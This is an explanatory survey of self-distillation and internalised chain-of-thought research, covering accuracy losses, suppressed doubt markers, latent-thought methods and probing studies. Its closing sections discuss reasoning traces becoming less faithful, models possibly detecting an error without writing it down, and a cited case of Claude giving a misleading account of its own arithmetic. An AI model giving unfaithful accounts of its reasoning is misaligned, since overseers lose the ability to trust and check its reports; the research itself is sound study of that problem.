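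A cap can reverse the direction of training in the two-token example. Before capping, "so" contributes 0.29 to KL(*T*‖*S*) and "wait" contributes −0.09. A cap of 0.05, the value Li, Xue and colleagues used, turns the term for "so" into a constant, which no longer affects training. The remaining term falls as the student makes "wait" more likely, so training would now raise the probability of "wait". Real vocabularies have many more tokens, but training in two studies that both "minimise the divergence" may move the same word's probability in opposite directions.

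### Losing the words for doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues reported that training of this kind could badly damage mathematical reasoning. They used SDPO, a closely related method from Hübotter and colleagues, on about 14,000 problems. They wrote the objective with KL(*S*‖*T*), the direction that gives 0.32 in the example, but trained with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

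When taught by a copy of itself that saw the solution, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 40% of its initial 54.7% score on AIME 2024, while GRPO raised the score to 56.0%. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B lost 12% of its score and Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%.

Kim and colleagues tested how a solution changes a model's writing. They gave the DeepSeek model 100 problems it could solve only some of the time and counted ten markers of doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

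| What the model saw | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Markers of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Question and final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Question and full solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model saw the full solution, it wrote less and expressed doubt less often, with uncertainty markers falling from about 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5. The student learned to do the same. A language model counted an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after self-distillation. The student lost less accuracy when the teacher saw only the final write-up.

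Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing expressions of doubt cause the loss of accuracy by running GRPO again with a penalty whenever the model wrote one of the ten markers, even in a correct solution. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, but by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing these markers can do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the original loss the suppression explains. The researchers suggest that the ten markers miss many ways of expressing doubt.

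An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), tested this off-policy. It fine-tuned four models on 800 of their own traces, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. All four got worse on AIME 2024, including the DeepSeek model, which fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so the drops amount to between two and six problems per model.

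Kim and colleagues told the teacher to reason in full and include as much uncertainty as possible, but this did not solve the problem. The teacher's uncertainty markers rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, far below 182.5, and the student still lost much of its accuracy.

One AIME problem shows how a model can fail when it doesn't check its work. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. The self-distilled model correctly worked out that the top row's digits add up to 8 and each column's digits add up to 9. It then counted ten options for each column, multiplied them to get 1,000, and treated every combination as valid, ignoring the condition on the top row. The model trained with GRPO kept that condition, checked its work several times, and reached the correct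 answer, 45.

#### Where shorter traces help

In chemistry, the same method had made traces shorter and answers more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to the variety of problems. The chemistry set contains only six main types of problem, and the test questions are of the same types, so a model can learn a procedure and apply it directly. The mathematics tests contain unfamiliar problems.

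They tested this by varying the number of mathematics problems in training. With 128 or fewer problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and responses were up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. Performance on unseen problems suffered most with the smallest training sets, so a developer who evaluated the model only on familiar problems could mistake the loss of self-checking for greater efficiency.

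### Tokens where the reasoning could branch

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues studied models trained to write long traces with checks and changes of direction. They gave the teacher full solutions and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the loss. Average accuracy across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT fell for all five thinking models they trained. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, for Qwen3-1.7B, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%, for OLMo-7B-Think.

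The solution in the teacher's prompt caused much of the harm. When Qwen3-1.7B learned on-policy from the larger Qwen3-8B, its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% if the teacher's prompt contained no solution, but fell to 35.0% if it did. These two runs used ordinary distillation, not self-distillation, but they differed only in whether the teacher was given a solution.

The evidence is weaker that self-distillation benefits instruction-tuned models, which follow requests but do not write such long deliberations. After training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, two of them improved by only 0.6 percentage points each. Of the matching thinking models, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6, the largest gain of the four. A safer reading is that self-distillation had little effect on the instruction-tuned models and was riskier for the thinking ones.

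To locate the effect, Kaur and colleagues looked for forks, positions where several continuations are plausible. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher's most likely next token had a probability below 0.25. In traces from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the median share of positions that were forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher was given a full solution. In the instruction-tuned version, the share stayed near 6%.

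They also compared the two models' probabilities for words the student had written, using ln *T* − ln *S*. In the pens example this is −1.79 for "wait" and +0.31 for "so". In one real trace, which ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The informed teacher's score for "wait" was −4.97, meaning that it gave the word a probability over 100 times lower than the student did. In another trace, which reached the right answer, "but" scored −12.70. The teacher was again the larger Qwen3-8B, which tended to favor such words when it was not shown a solution.

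After actual self-distillation, the five thinking models used these words slightly less often. Per thousand tokens, markers of checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35, markers of backtracking from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that this decline caused the loss of accuracy. They suspect that the visible words are only part of the explanation, since reasoning can also branch at an ordinary mathematical step.

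The self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They fell behind when both could write up to 38,000 tokens, because they stopped earlier and gained less from the higher limit.

### Why the studies disagree

All four studies trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and tested it in thinking mode, but their training differed in several ways at once.

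| Study | Divergence | Thinking mode in training (student / teacher) | Longest training trace, in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | KL(*T*‖*S*), capped | off / on | 1,024 | 37.1% to 42.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Jensen–Shannon | on / on | 20,480 | lost 46% of its score (AIME 2024 only) |
| Kaur and colleagues | Jensen–Shannon | on / on | 4,096 | 37.2% to 30.8% |
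| Li, Xue and colleagues | KL(*T*‖*S*), capped | on / on | 1,024 | 34.0% to 35.3% |

Li, Xue and colleagues tried to separate these factors in September 2026 and found that much of the gain in Zhao and colleagues' set-up probably came from using a teacher with thinking mode on and a student with it off. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen3, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2% with this pairing when the teacher had the solution, and to 55.4% when it didn't. Accuracy fell to 50.7% when both had thinking mode on and the teacher had the solution. The student seems to have learned mainly to behave like a thinking model.

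The choice of divergence also matters, and the best one depends on the model. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.3 points with the capped KL(*T*‖*S*) and lost 2.7 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 4.7 points with the capped KL and 1.4 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

In some comparisons, the content of the privileged information mattered surprisingly little. Across five models, with training traces of up to 1,024 tokens, the student's score fell by an average of 1.0 point whether the teacher was given the right solution or an unrelated problem and solution. With shorter traces of 256 tokens, the score rose by 0.9 points with the right solution and fell by 0.7 with the unrelated one. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9% when the teacher was given correct answers and 42.2% when it was given wrong ones. A solution in the prompt therefore does more than supply information, because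 any long insertion changes how the teacher continues the text.

These results also show that a student can lose accuracy without its traces getting shorter. With thinking on for both models, Li, Xue and colleagues' students lost 2.8 points while their responses grew 18% longer. The cap on the divergence might explain some of the difference, since it can remove the pressure against words like "wait".

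The training can also fail outright. Li, Xue and colleagues applied it to a version of Qwen3-4B that had had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and the model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 2.0%. The share of answers in the required format dropped from 89% to 3%, so much of the lost accuracy was due to a general breakdown rather than a subtle loss of reasoning skill.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* reports another explanation for failures in mathematics. The student cannot see the solution that made the teacher prefer one word to another, so it can learn only an average over teachers that see different solutions. In the pens example, a teacher might favour "so" after a correct 31 and "wait" after a mistaken 33. A student that can't tell which case it is in will learn a compromise that may suit neither.

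### Proposed repairs

Most repairs change what the teacher sees or which tokens it teaches. *Beyond Imitation: Reflective On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does both. The model compares each failed attempt with its own shortest successful attempt at the same problem, then writes a short note on what went wrong and quotes the first mistaken sentence. The teacher sees this note instead of the solution, and training excludes everything before the quoted sentence. Zhao and Ma's group had found that the usual method put more pressure on the valid steps before an error than on the error itself. Their version did better than SDPO and GRPO on science questions and tool use, but Kim's and Kaur's groups had found the losses on competition problems.

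Finding the student's error may be the hard part for the teacher. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) points to evidence that locating a mistake can require written reasoning, which a teacher that only scores tokens doesn't produce. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) found that the teacher increasingly accepts the student's errors as they accumulate, even with the solution in its prompt. The paper's remedy is to select the points in a trace from which the teacher can still recover.

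Other methods give the teacher less to copy. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) averages the predictions of teachers that see different parts of the solution. *TeachBack* (2026) uses partial solutions and feedback from the student, so that the teacher uses the solution to check its reasoning instead of following it. Showing the teacher less is not always better, however. Showing it only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, but more harm in Li, Xue and colleagues' experiments. On tasks where models act in an environment, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information and found that detailed examples often helped, though less consistently for thinking models.

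A few methods no longer always move the student toward the teacher. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, describe one in which the reward for a correct answer sets the direction of the change and the teacher sets only its size. Another, AntiSD, trains the student away from the informed teacher on mathematical problems, which would make "wait" more likely in the two-token example. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, concludes that the harm comes from the nature of the privileged information and not from self-distillation itself. The results with unrelated solutions suggest that the prompt's effect on the teacher's style also matters.

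### Sounding sure without the solution

Kim and colleagues describe the informed teacher's reasoning as more confident and linear. The teacher can reason this way because it has the solution. Kaur and colleagues found that models with a solution in the prompt wrote much shorter traces and remained highly accurate. The trained students learned this style and also wrote shorter traces, but they did not match that accuracy on long problems.

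This makes their rationales harder to use, because "wait" and "maybe" give a reader some warning that a step may be wrong. The self-distilled model's solution to the grid problem gave little warning before it reached 1,000. But these studies measured accuracy, length, markers of doubt and next-token probabilities, not whether the rationales were faithful.

A confident trace could accurately describe the computation of a model that no longer checks its work. Kim and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's average uncertainty about its next token fell from 0.378 to 0.248 after self-distillation, so the change affected more than a few words. If the model multiplied the three tens without considering the top row, its solution to the grid problem was wrong but faithful. However, a model might still detect a possible error and have learned not to write it down, in which case the trace would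 omit something that affects the answer. Uncertainty about the next token can't distinguish these cases, because it also falls when a model only learns which words to avoid.

A model that writes "wait" isn't always checking its work, as Du and colleagues' geometry example showed. If training removed only the "waits" that don't accompany a real check, the remaining text would better reflect how the model reached its answer.

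Running the editing test before and after self-distillation could help tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the original model, given the pens trace with 36 changed to 38, writes "wait" and recovers to 31. If the trained student goes straight on to 33, it has lost the check as well as the word "wait". If it still answers 31 but no longer mentions the error, its rationale has become less faithful because it leaves out the correction.

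## Can a model stop writing its steps and keep the accuracy?

In the mathematics experiments, students wrote less because they copied a teacher that already had the solution. Internalisation is meant to shorten the output, mainly to reduce computation, since most of a reasoning model's tokens are in the trace. A model can often drop its steps and lose little accuracy on short, regular tasks, but it loses a lot on competition mathematics and on puzzles harder than the training examples.

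### Training on the answers that reasoning produced

The simplest method keeps the answers and throws the reasoning away:

1. The model answers each question several times, writing out its reasoning.
2. The developers take the majority answer and drop the question if there is no majority. They don't need to know the correct answer.
3. They delete the reasoning and fine-tune the same model to give the majority answer straight after the question.

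For the pens question, the training text would be the question followed by "31". As in STaR, the model learns off-policy from its own earlier outputs, but here the target leaves out the reasoning trace. Researchers introduced the method in 2024 as System 2 distillation, after psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. They tested it on Llama-2-70B-chat, which has 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for small models.

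One task was to join the last letters of several words. The model scored 30.0% when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After training on answers from the rephrasing method, it scored 98.0% without rephrasing. Training on the model's own direct answers, with the same majority filter, raised the score to 69.5%, so not all of the gain came from reasoning. On a task about tracking coin flips, distillation raised the direct-answer score from 56.1% to 75.7%, close to the 77.2% the original model reached with rephrasing.

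The method failed when the researchers used it to distil ordinary chains of thought on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They concluded that this kind of reasoning is harder to distil. But only 56.8% of the majority-vote answers used for training were correct, so poor training data may also have contributed to the failure.

### Deleting the trace a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the steps gradually. They first fine-tuned a model on complete traces and answers. They then deleted the first few tokens of every trace, continued fine-tuning on what was left, and repeated this until only the answer remained. For a trace with tokens *z₁* to *z_m*, of which the first *s* are gone, the loss is

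−log p(*zₛ₊₁*, …, *z_m*, *y* | *x*)

which becomes −log p(*y* | *x*) once *s* reaches *m*. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. (The researchers wrote all numbers with their digits reversed, which makes the steps easier to predict.) The next target lacks the first digit of the steps, the one after that lacks two, and the last target is the product alone.

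Each deletion changed the loss abruptly, which made training unstable. The researchers reset the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, whenever they removed more tokens. About 2% of the time, they also removed a few more tokens than the schedule required, to expose the model to the next stage early. Deleting from the end of the trace worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. The researchers suspect that a model can spread the early steps over the whole question, whereas the late steps depend on earlier ones and must be computed in the few positions left.

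The best-known result comes from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters that was already old in 2024. After staged deletion, it multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps. It scored 100% when it wrote the steps, but took 11 times as long. When trained on answers alone, it solved none of these problems and only 29% of those with four-digit numbers. The model therefore needed the written steps to learn the task, but not to do it afterwards. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes this as a more general effect, in which internalised reasoning leads a network to representations that direct training rarely finds.

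The process was slow and fragile. The steps for a nine-digit problem take 246 tokens, and the researchers could remove only eight per pass through the data, so removing them all took about 31 passes over 808,000 problems. Training on seven-digit numbers failed when they removed 16 tokens per pass. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, but one model solved the task and the other failed. GPT-2 Small never managed 11-digit problems without writing any steps, but a version that had internalised some of them stayed above 70% accuracy at four times the original speed.

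A script wrote the multiplication steps, so this is not strictly self-distillation. Deng and colleagues do compare each stage to context distillation, because the model learns to work without a token it had just been writing.

### Matching the state just before the answer

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written steps with latent thoughts. Each latent thought is the model's state after its last layer, which a small added network transforms and feeds back as the next input. One model learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it reads a question with a correct written trace and learns to write the trace and the answer. As the student, it reads only the question, produces six latent thoughts and then answers.

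The loss has three terms, with weights *a*, *b* and *c*:

*L* = *a* *L*_teacher + *b* *L*_student + *c* *L*_match

*L*_teacher is the usual fine-tuning loss on the trace and answer. *L*_student is the same loss on the answer alone, given the latent thoughts. If the model has *M* layers, the matching term is

*L*_match = (1/*M*) Σ |*h*_teacher − *h*_student|

where the sum runs over the layers and each *h* is the state at one particular token, the colon in "The answer is:". This term changes only the student's states. The colon comes immediately before the answer, so in the teacher's run its state should already reflect the written reasoning. Training pushes the student to arrive at the same state by way of its latent thoughts.

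The researchers left the last step out of the teacher's traces. For the pens question, the trace would include "36" but not "then 31". If it included the 31, the teacher could copy that number to the answer, and the teacher's state at the colon would contain little else worth imitating.

CODI uses a teacher with privileged information, but the information is not the model's own reasoning. The traces come from a version of GSM8K that earlier researchers had expanded with GPT-4. Deng and colleagues used the same data for their word problems, which allows a rough comparison of accuracy (%) on GSM8K:

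| Model (source of figures) | Writes steps | Trained on answers alone | Staged deletion | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (Shen and colleagues) | 44.1 | 19.1 | 30.1 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B (Shen and colleagues) | 61.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 | 55.6 |
| Phi-3, 3.8B (Deng and colleagues) | 74 | 28 | 31 | not tested |
| Mistral, 7B (Deng and colleagues) | 68 | 38 | 51 | not tested |

With GPT-2, CODI almost matched the accuracy of writing out the steps, but with the larger Llama model it fell six points short. Coconut, an earlier method that replaces trace tokens with latent thoughts in stages, reached 34.1% with GPT-2. Deleting the trace in stages helped some models much more than others, and Llama scored lower with this method than when trained on answers alone.

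These traces were unusually short, typically about 20 tokens, because they contained only equations. When Shen and colleagues used traces with full sentences, GPT-2's accuracy with staged deletion fell to 3.2%. CODI scored 35.3%, slightly above the 34.8% of a model that wrote the sentences out, and answered 5.9 times as fast. With equation-only traces, it was 2.7 times as fast.

### Answering from a cut-off trace

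Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, left the model free to write a trace but trained it to cope when someone cuts the trace short. Teacher and student start as the same reasoning model, and the teacher stays fixed. For each question:

1. The teacher writes a full trace *r* and an answer *y*.
2. The training program picks a random fraction between 0 and 1 and keeps only that much of the trace, from the beginning. Call the remaining part *r′*.
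3. Training moves the student's probabilities for the answer, given *r′*, towards the teacher's probabilities given all of *r*.

The loss is KL(*p*_teacher(*y* | *x*, *r*) ‖ *p*_student(*y* | *x*, *r′*)). It covers only the answer tokens, so it does not directly supervise the student's reasoning, and it does not use the correct answers. The privileged information is the rest of the model's own trace, and the training is off-policy.

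Silvestri and Cetin trained five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested each model by stopping it after a fixed number of reasoning tokens and making it answer. The table shows how the accuracy (%) of Qwen3-4B changed with training. Each column shows a separate student, trained on the same kind of problem as the test. Countdown is the arithmetic puzzle that Kaur and colleagues used, and Dolci is a set of harder mathematics problems.

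| Reasoning tokens allowed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3 to 63.5 | 21.2 to 25.8 | 26.0 to 35.1 | 9.3 to 11.8 |
| 512 | 83.2 to 92.1 | 45.4 to 58.0 | 60.3 to 63.2 | 11.5 to 15.5 |
| 2,048 | 93.6 to 93.8 | 80.8 to 85.6 | 76.6 to 78.3 | 17.2 to 19.9 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 to 93.6 | 91.4 to 91.2 | 84.9 to 81.3 | 34.2 to 24.2 |

The students did better when the token limit was tight. They also wrote shorter traces when they had plenty of room, even though nothing in the loss directly rewarded this. At the largest limit, the student scored 10 points below the original model on Dolci, although Silvestri and Cetin describe the differences there as increasingly trivial. Increasing the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens raised the original model's score on those problems by 10.9 points and the student's by only 1.4, which suggests the student had usually stopped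 reasoning by 4,096 tokens. Kaur and colleagues' self-distilled students fell behind at high limits for a similar reason.

The choice of training problems seems to matter too. When a student was trained on GSM8K instead, its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 39.3% on Dolci at the full limit, but fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on MATH-500. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, another reasoning model of about the same size, gained 13.2 points on MATH-500 at the full limit and lost 3.6 on GSM8K.

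### Where accuracy suffers

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the reasoning trace a model had to do without. They used on-policy self-distillation with KL(*S*‖*T*), but instead of a reference solution, the teacher sees the first part of a successful trace that the model wrote. Thinking mode is on for the teacher and off for the student. If the teacher sees the whole trace, its next step is to write the final solution, so the student learns to start with the solution.

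The table gives accuracy (%) for Qwen3-4B, with the average number of tokens in brackets. Separate students learned from GSM8K and from graph colouring, the puzzle of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour.

| Test | Thinking on, before training | Thinking off, before training | Student, 70% of trace internalised | Student, whole trace internalised |
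|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.2 (2,332) | 86.1 (258) | 92.9 (1,124) | 91.4 (302) |
| AIME 2025 | 61.1 (18,190) | 18.9 (5,552) | 44.4 (13,146) | 17.8 (1,609) |
| Graph colouring | 91.9 (6,185) | 29.2 (1,576) | 97.5 (3,274) | 11.5 (67) |
| Graph colouring, harder graphs | 45.4 (15,489) | 13.7 (1,254) | 79.5 (6,906) | 10.5 (66) |

On GSM8K, dropping the whole trace lowered accuracy by less than three points and cut the output to about an eighth of its length. But the student still wrote about 300 tokens, enough for a worked solution to a school problem, so it had not learned to do the arithmetic without writing it out. On AIME 2025 it solved about 5 of the 30 problems, compared with 18 for the model in thinking mode. On MATH-500 the two modes started within two points of each other, so there was little accuracy to lose. In graph colouring, the fully internalised student wrote almost nothing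 except the colouring, and its accuracy fell by 80 points.

Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model can't fully internalise graph colouring. But when they used ordinary off-policy fine-tuning to train Qwen3-4B on the final colourings alone, it solved 88.7% of new graphs of the kind it was trained on, in 68 tokens. That run had 30,000 training steps, compared with 200 for the on-policy run, so the difference in results may reflect the amount of training as well as the method.

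However, the fine-tuned model had learned a narrow skill. On two sets of harder graphs it scored 11.4% and 26.2%, while the original model in thinking mode scored 45.4% and 62.1%. The fine-tuned model scored zero on GSM8K because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens. *Learning through Internalization* also reports that internalised reasoning generalises poorly to unfamiliar problems, and cites a similar finding in arithmetic by Lin and colleagues (2025). CODI is a partial exception. On three other sets of word problems, its GPT-2 student slightly outscored the version that wrote its steps. But those problems are still school arithmetic, and the Llama student did worse than its step-writing counterpart on all three sets.

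On graph colouring, students trained to internalise part of the trace beat their teacher with about half the tokens. Kalwar and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing part of the computation moved into the model's parameters. Their GSM8K results make other explanations plausible. There, a student whose teacher had no trace in its prompt also wrote less, using 1,061 tokens compared with 2,332 in thinking mode. Its output was even shorter than that of students trained to internalise 30% or 50% of the trace. A shorter trace is therefore weak evidence that the missing steps now happen inside the model.

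In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tried staged deletion on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on traces from two larger teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Progressively shortening the traces brought little benefit, which they attributed to the traces' length and diversity. Length alone would be a practical obstacle. At Deng and colleagues' rate of eight tokens per pass, deleting a 2,300-token trace, about what Qwen3-4B writes for a school problem, would take nearly 290 passes.

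Heddaya and colleagues also cut traces short at test time, after ordinary fine-tuning. The students compensated by writing more after the reasoning section, which offset much of the saving in tokens. Counting only the tokens inside the trace can therefore overstate how much a model has internalised. Silvestri and Cetin's tests allowed up to 200 tokens for the answer after the cut, so their models could also have written out some steps there.

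### Shorter written traces as an alternative

A model that can't do without steps may still manage with fewer. Heddaya and colleagues compared shortened training targets and found that training on the solution the teacher presents to the user after its reasoning gave the best balance of accuracy and length. It also worked better than training on generic summaries of the same length.

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, measured how much accuracy students lose when they train on shortened reasoning traces. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers and had other models rewrite them at 9% to 21% of their original length. They then trained students with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters on questions about mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Training on the rewritten traces made the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter, but full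 traces gave higher accuracy in every configuration. With the larger teacher, a fully fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6% when trained on complete traces and 83.4% or 81.7% when trained on rewritten ones, depending on which model rewrote them.

Removing the trace was much worse. The same student scored 55.0% after full fine-tuning on answers alone, and almost all of its responses ran to the length limit. The smallest student scored 0.1%. Training only a small set of added parameters was more stable and brought the larger student to 78.1%. With the same training method and the shortest rewritten traces, it reached 81.5%. Some of the damage from answer-only training therefore reflects a breakdown in the model's output rather than a limit on how much reasoning it can do silently.

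Most of the smaller students did worse when trained on original traces cut to the length of the rewritten ones than when trained on the rewritten ones. The 9-billion-parameter student did about as well with cut traces as with the shortest rewritten ones, but after full fine-tuning on the cut traces it wrote roughly twice as much reasoning.

### What remains to check

A model that outputs only "31" gives a reader no rationale to test. A researcher can ask it afterwards how it got the answer, and it may well write "36, then 31". But the model generates that explanation as a new output, with the question and its answer already in its context. Changing the 36 to 38 can't alter an answer already given, so the editing test no longer applies. Claude's misleading account of adding 36 and 59 was an explanation of this kind.

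Deng and colleagues list the loss of readable steps as a limitation of their method. They suggest training models to work both with and without written steps, so that users can choose between speed and a readable trace. CODI's model already learns to do both. But a written trace would come from a separate run, and the model might reach the same answer differently when it uses latent thoughts. Researchers have to look at the model's internal states to find out what happens when it doesn't write its steps.

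Models that have internalised only part of their reasoning write traces with a piece missing. Kalwar and colleagues had a language model judge the graph-colouring traces of Qwen3-8B students. It found abrupt openings in none of the original model's traces, in 94% of traces from students that had internalised 30% of the reasoning, and in all traces at 50% and 70%. In one example at 70%, the trace began by listing colours for eight points of the graph without deriving any of them, and seven of the eight matched the final answer. A reader could check that colouring against the graph but couldn't tell from the trace how the model had reached it. In the examples at 30% and 50%, the model opened in mid-thought and then started again from the first point, so it wrote out steps it was supposed to have internalised.

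Truncation training has a more direct effect on faithfulness. Silvestri and Cetin's method trains the student to give the teacher's answer wherever the trace is cut. The student should answer 31 whether it sees no trace, "36", or "36, then 31", so the loss is lowest when the missing text makes no difference. The method therefore rewards an unchanged answer, which Lanham and colleagues, in their own truncation tests, took as a sign that the answer did not depend on the rest of the trace.

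Even after this training, the GSM8K student scored 30 points lower with 128 reasoning tokens than with 8,192, so it still needed the later steps on many problems. It might also rely heavily on the early steps, for instance by reading 36 from the trace and subtracting 5 without writing the subtraction down. We can't tell from its success with short traces whether it would use a 38 put in place of the 36, because it never sees altered steps during training. But where it could already have answered from the first part of a trace, it no longer needs the later steps to produce the answer, even if they read like the reasons for it.

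## When the written steps are gone, does the model still compute them?

A model that answers "31" without writing any steps may have computed the intermediate value 36, or it may have reached 31 another way. To find out which, researchers have examined models trained by staged deletion, as well as CODI and Coconut, which use latent thoughts instead of written steps. On short arithmetic problems, they usually find the intermediate values, and changing those values changes some of the answers. On longer chains, they find only the last one or two values. On logic puzzles, the latent thoughts are hardly necessary.

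Only CODI uses self-distillation, and even its traces came from a larger model. The others learned from traces that a script or a larger model wrote.

### Intermediate results, layer by layer

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave two models chains of small sums, such as "E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1", and made them give A immediately. One was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained by staged deletion on school word problems. The other was Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general model told to answer directly. Yu trained probes to read each variable's value from every layer's state at the last token before the answer.

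In the trained model, each value became readable at a deeper layer than the one before, as if the model did one step and then the next. The number of layers therefore limited how many steps it could do. In three-step problems, the second value began to emerge clearly at layer 20 of 32, and in four-step problems at layer 23. In five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last two values. Its accuracy was 78.2% with three steps, 31.9% with four and 4.8% with five.

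Qwen answered 65.2% of the five-step problems correctly, but the probes reliably found only the first and last values. Yu suspects that the model guesses from experience. The evidence is weak because Yu probed only one position. A model could work out D while reading the line that defines it, and C on the next line, without carrying either value to the end of the prompt. When Yu reversed the lines, so that nothing could be worked out until the last one, Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems fell to 14.9%. This drop would be expected if Qwen had been calculating as it read, although a model that guesses from familiar patterns might also do worse.

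The trained model was even more sensitive to the format. When the lines were reversed, its accuracy on three-step problems fell to 13.7%, and the probes found only the starting value. When every number was divided by 10, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, while Qwen still scored 90.1%. So the model had learned to do steps without writing them, but mostly for problems in a familiar form. Yu didn't alter any of the values inside the model, so the study shows that these values appear in order but doesn't show that the answer depends on them.

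### How a trained model multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) worked out much of what a model does after staged deletion. They trained a two-layer model this way, from scratch, to multiply four-digit numbers, and it got every test problem right. A model with the same architecture trained on the products alone got fewer than 1% right, and a 12-layer model trained on the products alone did no better.

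Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as *a₀*, *a₁*, … and *b₀*, *b₁*, …. Digit *k* of the product, *cₖ*, then follows from

*sₖ* = Σ *aᵢbⱼ*, over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*

*ĉₖ* = *sₖ* + *rₖ₋₁*

*cₖ* = *ĉₖ* mod 10 and *rₖ* = ⌊*ĉₖ*/10⌋

Here *sₖ* is the sum of the digit products in one column, *rₖ* is the carry to the next column, and *ĉₖ* is the running sum. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8 (from 2 × 4), 10 (from 1 × 4 + 2 × 3) and 4 (from 1 × 3 plus the carry of 1). Their last digits are 8, 0 and 4, which read from right to left give 408.

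The model moves these products around with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The process has three stages:

1. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, such as *a₁* and *b₁*. The state at that token then stores information about their product.
2. When the model is about to write digit *k*, heads in the second layer look back at the tokens that store the products for that column. For *c₂*, these are *a₂b₀*, *a₁b₁* and *a₀b₂*. The heads also retrieve *a₁b₀* and *a₀b₁*, which the model needs for the carry.
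3. The model combines these into the running sum, which a probe can read from its state at that point, and writes the last digit.

The model trained on products alone never developed this arrangement. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit first and later learned *c₂*, but it never learned *c₃* to *c₆*, which depend on many products at once. When the researchers changed one digit of a factor, the model's predictions for the middle digits often did not change as they should have.

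To test their explanation, they trained another model without written steps but required two of its second-layer heads to predict *ĉₖ* for every digit. It reached 99% accuracy and developed a similar attention pattern. This is good evidence that the running sum was what direct training had failed to produce. The evidence for the circuit is less direct, because it comes from attention patterns, changes to the input digits and probes. They didn't overwrite a stored product to see whether the answer changed accordingly.

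For 12 × 34, the deleted steps were 48, 360 and 408, but the circuit works column by column, through 8, 10 and 4. It uses the same digit products, but there is no obvious reason for it to compute 48 or 360. The old trace would therefore describe the model's current computation poorly.

### Latent thoughts that store a number

CODI produces six latent thoughts before it answers, so researchers can check each one for intermediate results. Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Scratchpad Thinking* that the even-numbered thoughts store numbers and the odd-numbered ones carry out operations.

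In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent thought and 16 at the fifth. The final answer did not appear in the latent thoughts, probably because CODI's training traces leave out the last step.

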